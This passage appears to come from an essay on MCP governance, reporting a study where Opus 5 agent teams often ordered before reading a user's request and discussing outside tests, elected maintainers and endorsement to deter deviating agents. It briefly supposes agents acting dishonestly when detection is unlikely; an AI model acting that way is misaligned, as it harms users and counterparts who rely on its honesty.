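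The agents managed the computing budget through a shared MCP tool, so a common message format did not prevent these failures. More communication did not reliably help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded with about 70 per cent of urgent patients when the agents could message one another and 81 per cent when they could not, though they could still read shared notes.

Many failures came from bad timing. In group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of the teams' completed runs, somebody sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the MCP server to refuse orders until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed cases with Opus 5, teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time with this change and 46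 per cent without it.

This result suggests a way around part of the prisoner's dilemma. The server turned listening before committing from a rule of conduct into a condition for placing an order, so every agent had to do it whatever its developer preferred. This works only for conduct that the software at the other end can check. The server could ensure that an agent received a message, but not that the agent took it into account.

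The study also complicates the duty of loyalty. Yasskin and Capadisli hold that a user agent should put its user first when interests conflict. But when several users share a resource, their agents also need a procedure for settling competing claims. A coordinator can provide one, but it sees everybody's requests, which rival companies would seldom accept. Clear instructions sometimes worked too. In the clinic, they raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent with a coordinator.

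### Possible remedies

**Electing maintainers** would make MCP's leaders answerable to its contributors. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. MCP's contributors could likewise vote out a leader who favoured their employer's products. But large companies can pay many people to contribute, as they do at the IETF, so MCP would probably also need to limit how many leaders one company can employ. People who use MCP but don't contribute to it would still have no vote.

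AAIF could **reserve seats** for small tool developers, consumer groups and disability organisations. At CNCF, organisations that use its software but do not sell it elect two of the eleven members of the technical committee. Two such members at AAIF could not outvote the companies, but they would hear about plans early, and a duty to publish reasons for decisions would make them harder to ignore.

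**Outside tests** address the prisoner's dilemma more directly, because they raise the chance of catching a developer whose agents deviate. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios. Independent testers would have to keep other scenarios secret. They would also need a lot of money, because running all 74 of the scenarios being released once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Nottingham favours public funding for new internet technology, and such tests would be a sensible use for it. The tests would still miss agents that nobody submits. At AAIF's roundtable, Idit Levine of Solo.io said her own company's agents worried her less than "the one that I'm not running".

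**Endorsement by a formal body** would help most where developers are waiting for one another, as they may be with permissions for agents. The body would not have to choose a single winning protocol. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) recommends a few minimal building blocks, based on existing web standards, that different protocols could share. For rules of conduct, an endorsement needs consequences. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies and large companies could require certified servers for critical work, and that MCP's development kits could warn users about unverified ones. Nottingham wants competition regulators to presume that adopting a specification from a good open process is not anticompetitive. He opposes forcing companies to implement untested specifications because he expects that to produce bad technology.

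In the trading example, the penalty *F* could be the loss of a large customer's business, and outside tests could provide the chance of detection *q*. Honesty depends on the product of the two, so neither a certificate that nobody checks nor a test that no buyer cares about would achieve much.
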